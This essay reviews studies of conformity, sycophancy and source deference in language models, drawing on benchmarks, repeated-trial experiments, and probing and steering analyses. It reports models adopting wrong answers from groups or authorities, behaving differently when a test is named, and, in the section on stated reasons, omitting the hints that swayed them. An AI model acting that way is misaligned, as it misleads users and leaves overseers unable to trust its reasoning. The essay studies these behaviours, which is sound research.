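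*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark built from 3,299 reasoning questions. Its "conformity rate" is the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone but incorrectly after six other agents have answered. In one version, the six give a wrong answer. In another, they answer several earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer to the last one. In a third, they get the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were right.

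| Model | Group wrong, no history | Group wrong after being right | Group right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The figures in the last column are the highest on average, but they can't measure conformity in the ordinary sense, because the group is giving the right answer there and a model adds to the rate only by disagreeing with it. Weng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have learned to doubt the group. When the group was wrong, its good record made three models noticeably more likely to give its wrong answer, made Gemma 2 less likely to, and hardly affected Qwen2.

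Even when a test keeps only right answers, a model may still change its answer whenever anyone asks again. Hu and Qu (2026) measured this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* with six small open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read some inserted text, and answered again.

| Inserted text | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
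| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| Six lines asserting the *right* answer, with no speaker | 25.7% |

Most of the effect that a reader of a conformity test would attribute to the experts occurred without any experts. The panel added 12.9 points to the effect of the bare assertion, and only on multiple-choice questions. Adding plain persons reduced the effect. In the last row, all six lines repeated the answer that a model had just given, and the model still abandoned that answer a quarter of the time, which neither trust nor conformity can explain.

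Hu and Qu chose the wrong answer that each model already ranked highest among the wrong options, which made it easier to accept. Asserting a wrong option picked at random still overturned 60.7 per cent of right answers, but the figure fell to 15.2 per cent when the lines asserted an option that didn't exist. A bare assertion may also count as evidence, since somebody must have written it, and Hu and Qu allow for this. Their result shows that a test needs a speaker-free control to measure how much the speaker matters, but it doesn't show that the models ignore evidence.

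### Six frontier models and ten sentences

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou made the most informative recent measurement by asking a few questions many times instead of many questions once. They tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on ten sentences with a missing word, including one about the ______ destruction of a rainforest. The researchers chose this task because filling in a word is as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person.

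Each model first filled each blank freely in 100 separate conversations. Luna's most frequent word for the rainforest was "relentless". Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then suggested words that the tested model had never written. Some were close in meaning to the tested model's most frequent word ("unceasing"), some shared part of its meaning ("ongoing") and some were far from it ("limited").

Next came multiple-choice questions with four options: two of these words and two fillers far in meaning. Each model answered every question 100 times alone and 100 times with each of four group sizes (1, 2, 5 and 10 participants). The participants all chose whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often alone. The options appeared in a random order, and the researchers reused the same 100 orders in every condition, so option order can't explain a difference between conditions. They measured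 conformity as:

shift = share choosing the group's word with the group − share choosing it alone

| The model's most frequent word, paired with | Mean shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant increase at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another word it often wrote itself | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| A near-synonym it never wrote | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| A word of partly similar meaning it never wrote | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
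| A word far in meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

All six models conformed. When a model chose between two words it had written itself, ten participants shifted its choices toward the group's word by between 33 points (Opus) and 73 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models chose a filler in only 583 of nearly 198,000 trials, so they were moving to the group's word and not just answering more erratically. A single participant shifted choices between two of a model's own words by 22 points. On average, conformity increased as the group grew to five participants, then changed by less than 3 points in larger groups.

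Results on individual questions are less consistent than the averages. Luna wrote "relentless" more often than any other word when it could write anything, but chose it in none of 100 trials when "wholesale" was among the options. A forced choice can therefore change a model's answer even without a group. As a result, the group sometimes backed the word the model favoured when answering freely, because that word was the less popular of the two options. One model also moved away from the group's answer. It chose "deserted" over "empty" for an art gallery 43 per cent of the time when alone, but 2 per cent of the time when ten participants had chosen "deserted".

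The share of answers that match a group's can't show that the group has no influence when its answer is far from the model's own. In a sentence about a student's feeling when she sees trigonometry problems, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" in 100 trials alone, but chose it in 96 of 100 when five participants had. A word that doesn't come up in 100 trials probably has a probability below 3 per cent, so its log-odds rose from below −3.5 to about 3.2, a shift of at least 6.7. Nine experts produced a similar shift, 7.97, in Llama 3.3 70B.

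Sol never chose "excitement", with or without a group. If its probability without a group was one in a hundred million, a shift of 7.97 would raise it to about one in 35,000, and Sol would still be unlikely to choose it in 100 trials. The zeros in the last row may therefore mean that groups don't move models towards such words, or that groups have just as large an effect but the words start from a lower probability. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had no access to the probabilities that would settle this.

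Sol conformed less in larger groups, which is harder to explain as weighing evidence. It chose "anxiety" 96 times with five participants and 68 times with ten, and its average shift also fell for every type of question that showed a shift. Five more people agreeing on an answer should never make it less credible, unless their agreement is suspicious. Ten identical answers from numbered "participants" look like a psychology experiment, and a model that has read about such experiments might discount the answers. Nobody has tested whether this explains Sol's results.

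### When the prompt names the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, directly tests how recognizing an experiment affects a model's behavior. Its benchmark, PsyAgentBench, reruns classic psychology experiments while varying the system prompt and the content. The system prompt either names the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presents the task as routine. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. In the invented version of the Asch experiment, the model matches strings of symbols instead of line lengths.

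Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before each model replied. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed them when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed them in 83.3 per cent of trials with lines and 39.2 per cent of trials with symbols when it did. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1 per cent of trials either way.

Bose also added a sentence to the prompt that described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. With this persona and the experiment named, the results were:

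| Model | Textbook lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

A researcher who had tested only Llama 3.3 70B, and only on line judgments, would have reported replicating Asch's result. These numbers have at least three other interpretations.

The model may be recalling Asch's famous result, since its training text contains many accounts of the experiment, and repeating what the subjects did. Recall would produce a large effect with lines and a small one with symbols, as in Llama 3.3 70B. It explains gpt-oss-120B less well. That model's 83.3 per cent is more than twice the rate Asch found, so it isn't reproducing the statistic, though it could be following the popular lesson that people in this experiment give in. Bose found something similar with framing, people's tendency to prefer a sure thing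 when a choice is about gains and a gamble when it is about losses. Naming the framing experiment produced a larger effect on invented scenarios than on the textbook one, which recall of a particular number can't explain.

Another possible explanation is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves as a test subject would be expected to. This could explain why gpt-oss-120B with the agreeable persona conformed almost as much on symbols as on lines. But a model that detects a test of independence might just as well resist the group, because psychology textbooks explain that the group is lying. The 0 per cent conformity in the unnamed trials is therefore imperfect evidence of independence. A model may detect the test when five people all name an obviously wrong line, although this is less likely with strings of symbols.

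Alternatively, the name "Asch conformity experiment" may itself act as an instruction, because a model that plays whatever role its prompt describes could take the word "conformity" as telling it to conform. The persona sentence makes this more likely, since telling a model that it values group harmony is close to telling it to agree. Bose acknowledges that the wording overlaps with the behaviour being measured, and treats the persona results as effects of particular sentences rather than of a personality trait.

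The comparison between lines and symbols is also limited because the two versions weren't equally hard for every model. When answering alone, the Llama models made errors on up to 10 per cent of the symbol tasks, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none. Each version also used only one scenario, so the difference between 46.2 and 3.8 per cent, though too large to dismiss, may be partly due to these particular symbols.

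### Personas, refusals and a population of one

Bose describes three problems that affect psychology experiments on language models generally. One is that a persona can hide the effect an experiment is meant to test. In an experiment on returning favours, another agent either did the model a favour or didn't, and then asked for something costly. gpt-oss-120B always complied with an agreeable persona and almost never did with a sceptical, independent one, whether or not there had been a favour, so the results reflected only the persona. Conformity tests that place a model in a friendly team run the same risk.

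Refusals make conditions harder to compare because they remove more answers from some than from others. In the named textbook version of a task in which Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, the model refused in 23.8 per cent of trials without a persona but in only about 2 per cent with either persona. The remaining answers are therefore differently filtered samples. Bose's software at first classified the refusals as unreadable output because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

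Excluding refusals could also make conformity appear to rise when it has not. Suppose a model follows the group in 40 of 100 trials and disagrees in 60. If a new instruction turns 30 of the disagreements into refusals, the share of answers that follow the group rises from 40 to 57 per cent, though the model still follows the group in only 40 trials.

The third problem is that repeated answers from one model can't stand in for a population. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose tried to reproduce this effect by asking a model for its preference and what share of others would agree, then comparing the estimate with further runs of the same model. The model appeared to underestimate agreement by 4 to 18 points, but only because those runs agreed with each other far more than people do.

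Comparisons between models and Asch's students have this problem too. Asch's figure is an average over many people, who differed widely, whereas the 83.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120B comes from 120 trials with one model. More trials would measure that model's tendency more precisely, but they would not show how much models differ. For that question, the sample size is the number of models tested, which was three in Bose and six in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou.

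### Clear errors and near-ties

The two studies got different results, but their groups also gave different kinds of answers. Six frontier models followed groups of strangers in an unnamed test, while Bose's three models almost never did so when the test was unnamed. In both studies, models ignored the group when its answer was clearly wrong, such as a line of the wrong length or "excitement" for a student who dreads an exam. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models often followed the group when its answer was about as good as their own, such as "anxiety" for the same student.

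"Near-tie" here means close in meaning, not in probability, since Sol never chose "anxiety" when answering alone. If a group adds a limited amount to the log-odds of its answer, it will change the model's choice only when the model's initial preference is weaker than that amount. The preference should be weaker between two words that both fit the sentence than between a fitting word and an absurd one, even when the model always picks the same word.

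Other studies support this. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more when they had been less confident when answering alone. Across 57 school and university subjects, Llama 3 8B tended to conform more where it was less accurate (the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.78). Kawada and Kellis compared equally frequent errors and found that models more readily adopted a source's error when it matched an answer they already considered plausible.

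The main evidence against this reconciliation comes from experiments with images. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested 12 open models on pictures of lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots. It kept only the pictures for which a model, answering alone, gave the right answer a probability of 1. Every model still shifted towards the wrong answers it was told others had given, and some became almost certain to agree with the group. Models conformed more on harder pictures, with a correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity in one model, but a model's confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference.

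So models can follow a group into an error that is clear to us. Part of the reason may be that a probability reported as 1 in such a test may have been rounded. A probability of 0.9995 would round to 1, and its log-odds are 7.6, which a shift of 7.97 would reverse. The models also had to read the lengths and colours from a picture, and could reply with only one letter. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models in these studies, ignored the group in Bose's text version.

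The reconciliation also explains little about why models change their answers. A model that estimated the group's reliability would add a limited amount to the log-odds of the group's answer, but so would a model that tended to repeat words from the prompt. And gpt-oss-120B's switch from 0 to 83.3 per cent doesn't fit the pattern, because the name of the experiment didn't make the wrong line more plausible. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change something that would affect the answers under one explanation but not under the others.

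### Changes that separate the explanations

| Change | Explanations it separates | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Give a "friend" a better record than an "expert" | Estimate of reliability; response to a label | A model that follows the friend is using the record. One that follows the expert is using the label |
| Say that the answers are copies of one answer, or separate checks | Weighing evidence; repeating text | Copies should count for much less. If they don't, repetition is doing the work |
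| Order the model to ignore the others | Compliance; estimate or shortcut | A large drop suggests compliance. A small one may only mean that the model is bad at ignoring things |
| Make the answer secret or public | Evidence; response to social stakes | A difference can't come from evidence about the question, but it may come from a learned association |
| Compare a base model with its instruction-trained version | Habits from text; habits from assistant training | Conformity in the base model can't come from assistant training |
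| Give the experiment a wrong name | Recognising the set-up; obeying the name | If behaviour follows the wrong name, the name is acting as an instruction |

Researchers have tried most of these changes, though rarely together. The forecasters in Guan's village are a good example of how to give sources a track record. Stating a source's accuracy as a number is easier but reveals less. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma adopted a wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20 per cent, and 58.6 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude's rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The paper describes this as sensitivity to a stated number rather than calibration, because it doesn't establish how far each model should have moved.

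*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the labels that marked sources as more or less trustworthy while leaving their text unchanged. When the swap lowered sources' trust labels, models became less confident and requested more searches, as they should. But some also reversed their verdict on a claim, from supported to refuted or vice versa. In the main example, a 4-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of these reversals occurred where the swap had lowered the labels of all the highly trusted sources together. If all the sources become less reliable by the same amount, the evidence gets weaker but still favors the same verdict, so an estimate of reliability can't explain those reversals.

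For copied answers, statisticians have a standard for how much a group should count. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives it for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance:

effective number of sources = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent sources. Nine sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent sources, and nine perfect copies are equivalent to one. The study has two sources give three reports each about a yes-or-no fact. It varies how much the reports from one source depend on each other while keeping each report equally reliable. A model should respond to that change if it weighs evidence, but not if it only counts reports.

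Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of participants' answers with a single sentence saying that everyone so far had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, even though the sentence carries the same information. This suggests that presenting the answers as separate lines has a large effect.

Experimenters should be careful about ordering a model to ignore a source, because the order can change more than whether the model complies. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, a warning that a reporter's statements were not always accurate only slightly lowered a model's trust in him when it assessed him, from 0.83 to 0.77. The warning mainly made the model stop assessing him at all. An experimenter who saw only the final answers could mistake this for a lower estimate of his reliability.

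Bito and colleagues compared secret and public answers in a vote on fruit, using one wording for each. Bellina and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences saying that other participants would or wouldn't see the answer, and most of the 12 models they tested conformed more when the answer was public. A single phrase is unlikely to have produced this effect, so the result is better evidence that models respond to a description of an audience, though the response may still be a learned association.

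In all four model families that Zhu and colleagues tested, the base model conformed more than the instruction-trained one. Preference training therefore can't be the origin of this conformity, though it could have weakened it while adding a different habit, such as deferring to the user. Base models also have a strong tendency to continue any pattern they see. After five lines that each say "I choose B", a sixth is a likely continuation, whatever the correct answer is.

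Bose proposes running the test with a wrong name as a next step, but nobody seems to have done it. A researcher could tell a model that the line task is a study of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier, or call it "the Asch independence experiment". If gpt-oss-120B conformed under the usual name but stopped when "independence" replaced "conformity", the word would explain the result better than recall would, because the lines, the participants and the psychologist would be the same.

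None of these changes is decisive alone, and some need to be combined. Suppose a model follows a friend with a good record over an expert with a bad one. It might be estimating reliability, or it might be taking the user's mention of the record as a hint about which answer to give. The second explanation becomes a poor one if the model also gives less weight to sources that only repeat others, and still follows the friend when the user says she hopes the friend is wrong.

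### What the answers leave open

Passing all of these tests would be good evidence that a model trusts the friend, on the view that trust is a risk assessment, but not that it feels anything about him. Researchers could add a last stage in which the friend turns out to have lied, and see whether the model stops following him. It should, but this would be expected whether the model felt betrayed or only lowered its estimate of his honesty.

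The tests can't identify a unique mechanism, because different processes can give the same answers to every prompt in a finite set. They can, however, exclude an explanation that predicts the wrong answers. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns that sensitivity to cues doesn't guarantee trustworthy judgement. We also can't assume that a result will carry over to unfamiliar material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fail as stand-ins for human subjects when a scenario goes too far beyond their training data. Llama 3.3 70B's drop from 46.2 to 3.8 per cent shows how much results can depend on content.

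A model may follow sources through more than one mechanism. It could work out a forecaster's reliability when the prompt contains a log of his successes, and rely on the word "experts" when the prompt gives no other information about the source. Both would count as following a source, and an average over many prompts would combine them into a single rate of conformity.

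## Stated reasons and evidence from inside the model

Different processes can produce the same answer, so researchers also look for evidence in the reasons a model writes down and in the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Reasons that models write down

When PsyAgentBench's prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B usually chose the group's wrong line, but it also stated the right answer in its replies. In one reply, it wrote that it was following the group's consensus even though the correct line was 15 units long. A model that had misread the lengths was unlikely to write this, so the reply is evidence against misperception.

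A model's explanation for following the group doesn't reveal why it did so. The model produces the explanation the way it produces any other text. Its training text describes many of Asch's subjects who saw the right answer and went along with the group anyway, so the explanation may only be what such a subject would plausibly say.

To test how reliable such explanations are, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B when it isn't, and check whether replies that choose B acknowledge it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young gave 498 questions with six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models that reason at length before answering. The rate of acknowledgement varied from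 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models, and was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the professor's authority.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searches nearly the same replies for words such as "professor", "expert" and "authority". Of the replies that gave the professor's wrong answer, 58.8 per cent had such a word in both the reasoning and the final answer, 38.7 per cent had one only in the reasoning, and 2.4 per cent had none.

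By this count, the reasoning mentioned the professor about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent in *Lie to Me*, where another model judged the replies. The gap probably comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out" contains the keyword but doesn't attribute the answer to him. The keyword study also counted every reply that matched the professor's wrong answer, including mistakes the model would have made anyway, where there was no influence to acknowledge.

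The answers of gpt-oss-120B, one of the 12 models, matched a hint of any kind in 819 cases. Its reasoning mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of these cases, but its final answer never did. Yet in PsyAgentBench its output stated, without prompting, that it was following the group. Whether this model reports an influence seems to depend on the task, so the lack of a report doesn't show that there was no influence.

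Written reasoning can also affect the answer, because the model reads it before answering. Young cites Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. This method can show whether the reasoning affected the answer, but not why the model wrote it. A model might write "The professor is an expert, so B is probably right" because it has estimated the professor's accuracy, because it has learned to repeat experts, or because it is going along with what the user seems to want.

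### Reading and changing a model's internal numbers

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, and the next layer updates that list. Researchers treat each list as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers, such as whether a text is in French. A difference vector is the average list for one kind of prompt minus the average list for another:

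d = mean(h with the feature) − mean(h without it)

Here h is the list at a chosen layer and token. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of d to h while the model is running, or remove the part of h along d. If this changes the answers as expected, and a random vector of the same size doesn't change them, the answers depend on something that d captures.

Probing alone shows less. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) used 1,400 personal accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best probe in each model classified accounts as more or less trustworthy with 62 to 67 per cent accuracy.

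These figures are less impressive than they look, because two of the models have 1,024 heads each and the test set held only about 280 accounts. If half of the accounts counted as trustworthy, the best of 1,000 probes guessing at random would get about 60 per cent right. Yeo and colleagues also found that average activity differed between the two kinds of account, which is further evidence of a real signal, but the signal may be weak. It also concerns how sincere the writing seems to readers, not how often its author is right.

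A belief that probes can read inside a model may have no effect on the model's output. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model whose recommendations followed a belief when researchers altered it in the middle layers. Probes could still read the belief in higher layers, but altering it there no longer steered the recommendations. In a second model, the recommendations followed the altered belief about as often as expected by chance, which suggests that this model encoded beliefs without using them.

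### Two motives or two sentences?

Bito et al. computed two difference vectors from Llama 3.1 70B's internal state just before it produced its vote on fruit. The first was the state with a named ballot minus the state with a secret one. The second was the state when the colleagues in the scenario had studied the room minus the state when they hadn't. The researchers compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

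The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 of the model's 80 layers. It rose sharply in the last five, which Bito and colleagues attribute to the final step of producing an output, which both conditions share. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different internal mechanisms, though they describe the analysis as ongoing.

However, the prompts differ in more than the motive they are meant to evoke. The sentence about the ballot mentions names and votes and is in the system prompt. The sentence about the room mentions wall colour and lighting and is in the user's message, just before the colleagues' opinions. We would expect two unrelated sentences in different places to change the model's internal state in different ways, even if neither affected the vote. The convergence at the end also has an ordinary explanation, because any two changes that make "Banana"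 more likely should look similar just before the model writes it.

The researchers also computed the vectors by subtracting one condition from another, rather than votes that conformed from votes that didn't. The vectors therefore represent what the prompt described, whether or not it changed the model's vote.

A better test would start with many wordings of each condition, as Bellina and colleagues used when they told models that others would or wouldn't see their answers. Averaging over the wordings would remove much of the effect of any particular sentence. Researchers could also add a pair of sentences about something irrelevant, such as the chairs, to see how much two vectors differ when no motive is involved. They could then add the named-ballot vector when the ballot is secret. If the model began to side with its colleagues, even when those colleagues knew nothing about the room, that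 would be some evidence that the vector represents a response to being watched.

### Agreeing with users and deferring to sources

Studies of sycophancy have gone further by changing the model's internal numbers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. In a typical prompt, a user says he believes 18 − 12 is 5. The main tests used only questions the model answered correctly on its own.

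In early layers of Qwen3 30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Averaged across layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and changed no other behaviour by more than about one point. The researchers conclude that the model controls the two kinds of agreement separately.

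However, before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so the researchers pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single tendency to repeat the user's claim would also produce the pattern they found. Strengthening it would increase agreement with incorrect claims but couldn't increase agreement with correct ones. Weakening it would reduce agreement with correct claims and leave agreement with incorrect ones near zero. Their test on harder questions is more convincing, because the model already endorsed misinformation in about half of its answers and could have moved either way. In that test, the vector for sycophantic agreement still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour.

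*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's stated expertise affects how often models agree with the user's wrong opinion. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Calling the user a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal states for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. But the models agreed more with opinions introduced by "I believe" than by "they believe", even when the speaker's credentials were the same. If agreement depended on an estimate of the speaker's reliability, it should change with the credentials and not with the pronoun.

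To test what caused the agreement, Wang and colleagues copied the model's internal state from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it. This reduced sycophancy, and copying in the other direction increased it. In Llama they did this at layer 32, the last layer, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the swap is close to replacing one answer with another. The result confirms that the late state determines the output, but it is little evidence of how the user's opinion came to affect that state.

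Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, ran the test closest to the bank prompt. They compared "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]", where X was the same wrong answer. The first statement overturned 45 to 88 per cent of right answers in seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then computed one difference vector for the source and one for the user, and removed each in turn.

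| Model | Vector removed | Change in agreement with the wrong source | Change in agreement with the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user vector did little to stop these models from following the source. If they followed sources only to please the user, removing it should have had a much larger effect. The separation is one-sided in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source vector reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user vector did. The method also failed in two other models. In OLMo 2, removing a vector for the assistant persona had as large an effect as removing the source vector. In Gemma 4, the authority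 vector indicated that someone had endorsed an answer but didn't reliably control whether the model accepted it.

In a separate test on the first three models, Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged and shifted only the internal signal that distinguished a source from a user. Shifting it towards the user removed 55 to 61 per cent of the source's advantage. This is good evidence that the attribution itself affects the answer, but a model that had only learned to copy whatever follows "verified source" could also have such a signal.

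Internal evidence may be able to show why a model stops relying on a source when told to, which the change in its answers can't show. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied how a news outlet's name affects judgements of an article's credibility in models that read images as well as text. Steering reduced the outlet's influence by 41 per cent, whereas telling the model to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence in the article reduced it by 89 per cent. Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any source had little effect, so the wording or the task evidently matters. The large drop might mean that the outlet's influence had been compliance all along, or that the model had an estimate of the outlet's credibility and set it aside when told to. The second explanation would be better if the internal signal for the outlet's credibility stayed strong under the instruction while the answer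 stopped depending on it. The study does not establish whether the instruction works through that signal.

### What would reveal an estimate of reliability

To support the view that a language model follows sources because it implicitly models their reliability, researchers would need to find a single internal variable that represents a source's accuracy. This variable would have to update with the source's track record and carry over to new questions, and altering it would have to change the model's answers.

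For Guan's two forecasters, the variable should be higher for the man with the better record, whatever his name and however the log presents the results, and it should fall as the log records more failures. Researchers who find the variable using river forecasts should be able to use it, without refitting, to predict how far the model will follow the same man about rainfall and how far it will follow "domain experts" about a bank.

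Researchers could adapt the design of *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), which derives an authority vector from matched prompts. The prompts share a right answer and a claim that agrees with what the model already knows, but one gives the claim high authority and the other gives it low authority. The vector therefore can't simply encode the presence of an endorsement or a conflict with the model's own view. Replacing the wording about authority with a good or bad track record would bring the vector closer to a measure of accuracy.

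A steering vector that changes which document a model answers from doesn't by itself show that the model assessed the accuracy of either document. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model given two documents answered 51.5 per cent of questions from one of them. Steering raised that share to 74.7 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2 per cent.

Two further checks would help separate an estimate of a source's accuracy from a tendency to defer. The first uses yes-or-no questions, where a source who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. Lowering the estimate far enough should therefore push the model away from what the source said, while weakening a tendency to defer should only return the model to its own opinion. The second uses prompts with no source, where an estimate of a source's accuracy should have no effect. The authority vector in Kumar and Chopra's study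 fails this check. When they added it to prompts that didn't mention any source, OLMo 3.1 abandoned up to 58.8 per cent of its right answers.

A good estimate must also reflect how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose one adviser has been right 8 times out of 10 and another 80 times out of 100. For someone who began with no idea of their accuracy, the probability that an adviser with k successes in n attempts will be right next time is:

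p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This gives 0.75 for the first adviser and 0.79 for the second. If each is then wrong five times in a row, the first figure falls to 0.53 and the second only to 0.76. A model that stored only 0.75 and 0.79 couldn't update both correctly.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to coin tosses with nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models saw 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then saw new tosses that tested how firmly they held their predictions. They should have given either form the weight of 64 observations. Depending on the model, they gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 observations and the count the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave both forms the weight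 of 58 to 67 observations.

Steering could make a model predict as if it had seen a particular record of tosses. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses undid this change, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. Li and colleagues argue that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recompute its weight from the text each time.

If the same is true of sources, a model could respond sensibly to a forecaster's record without keeping a running estimate of the forecaster's reliability. Researchers who looked for that estimate after each line of the log might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model was using a shortcut. They would do better to look when the model answers, though even then they might find a variable that changes the answer without encoding the weight of the evidence.

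No study described here has applied the whole test to any variable. Kumar and Chopra's vector changed answers and carried over to other tasks in several models, but they varied how authoritative a source sounded and never gave it a track record.

If a variable did pass, we would know that the model relies on sources for the truth because it estimates that they are accurate. This is epistemic reliance, and on the risk-assessment view it is also trust. But a weather service's program could pass too, if it kept a success rate for each station, revised that rate after every forecast and used it to weight the station's next reading. The program would have neither the belief that the station has made a commitment, which Hawley requires for trust, nor the readiness to feel betrayed, which Baier and Holton require.

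Researchers could test whether a model represents more than a source's accuracy by showing it one forecaster who lied and another who made honest mistakes equally often. If the model's internal states for the two men differed only in how accurate it expected each to be, it would be treating lies as errors. If they differed in some other way, the model might be holding the liar responsible, or it might only be representing how people feel about liars, as the emotion patterns in Claude represent the feelings of characters in a story.
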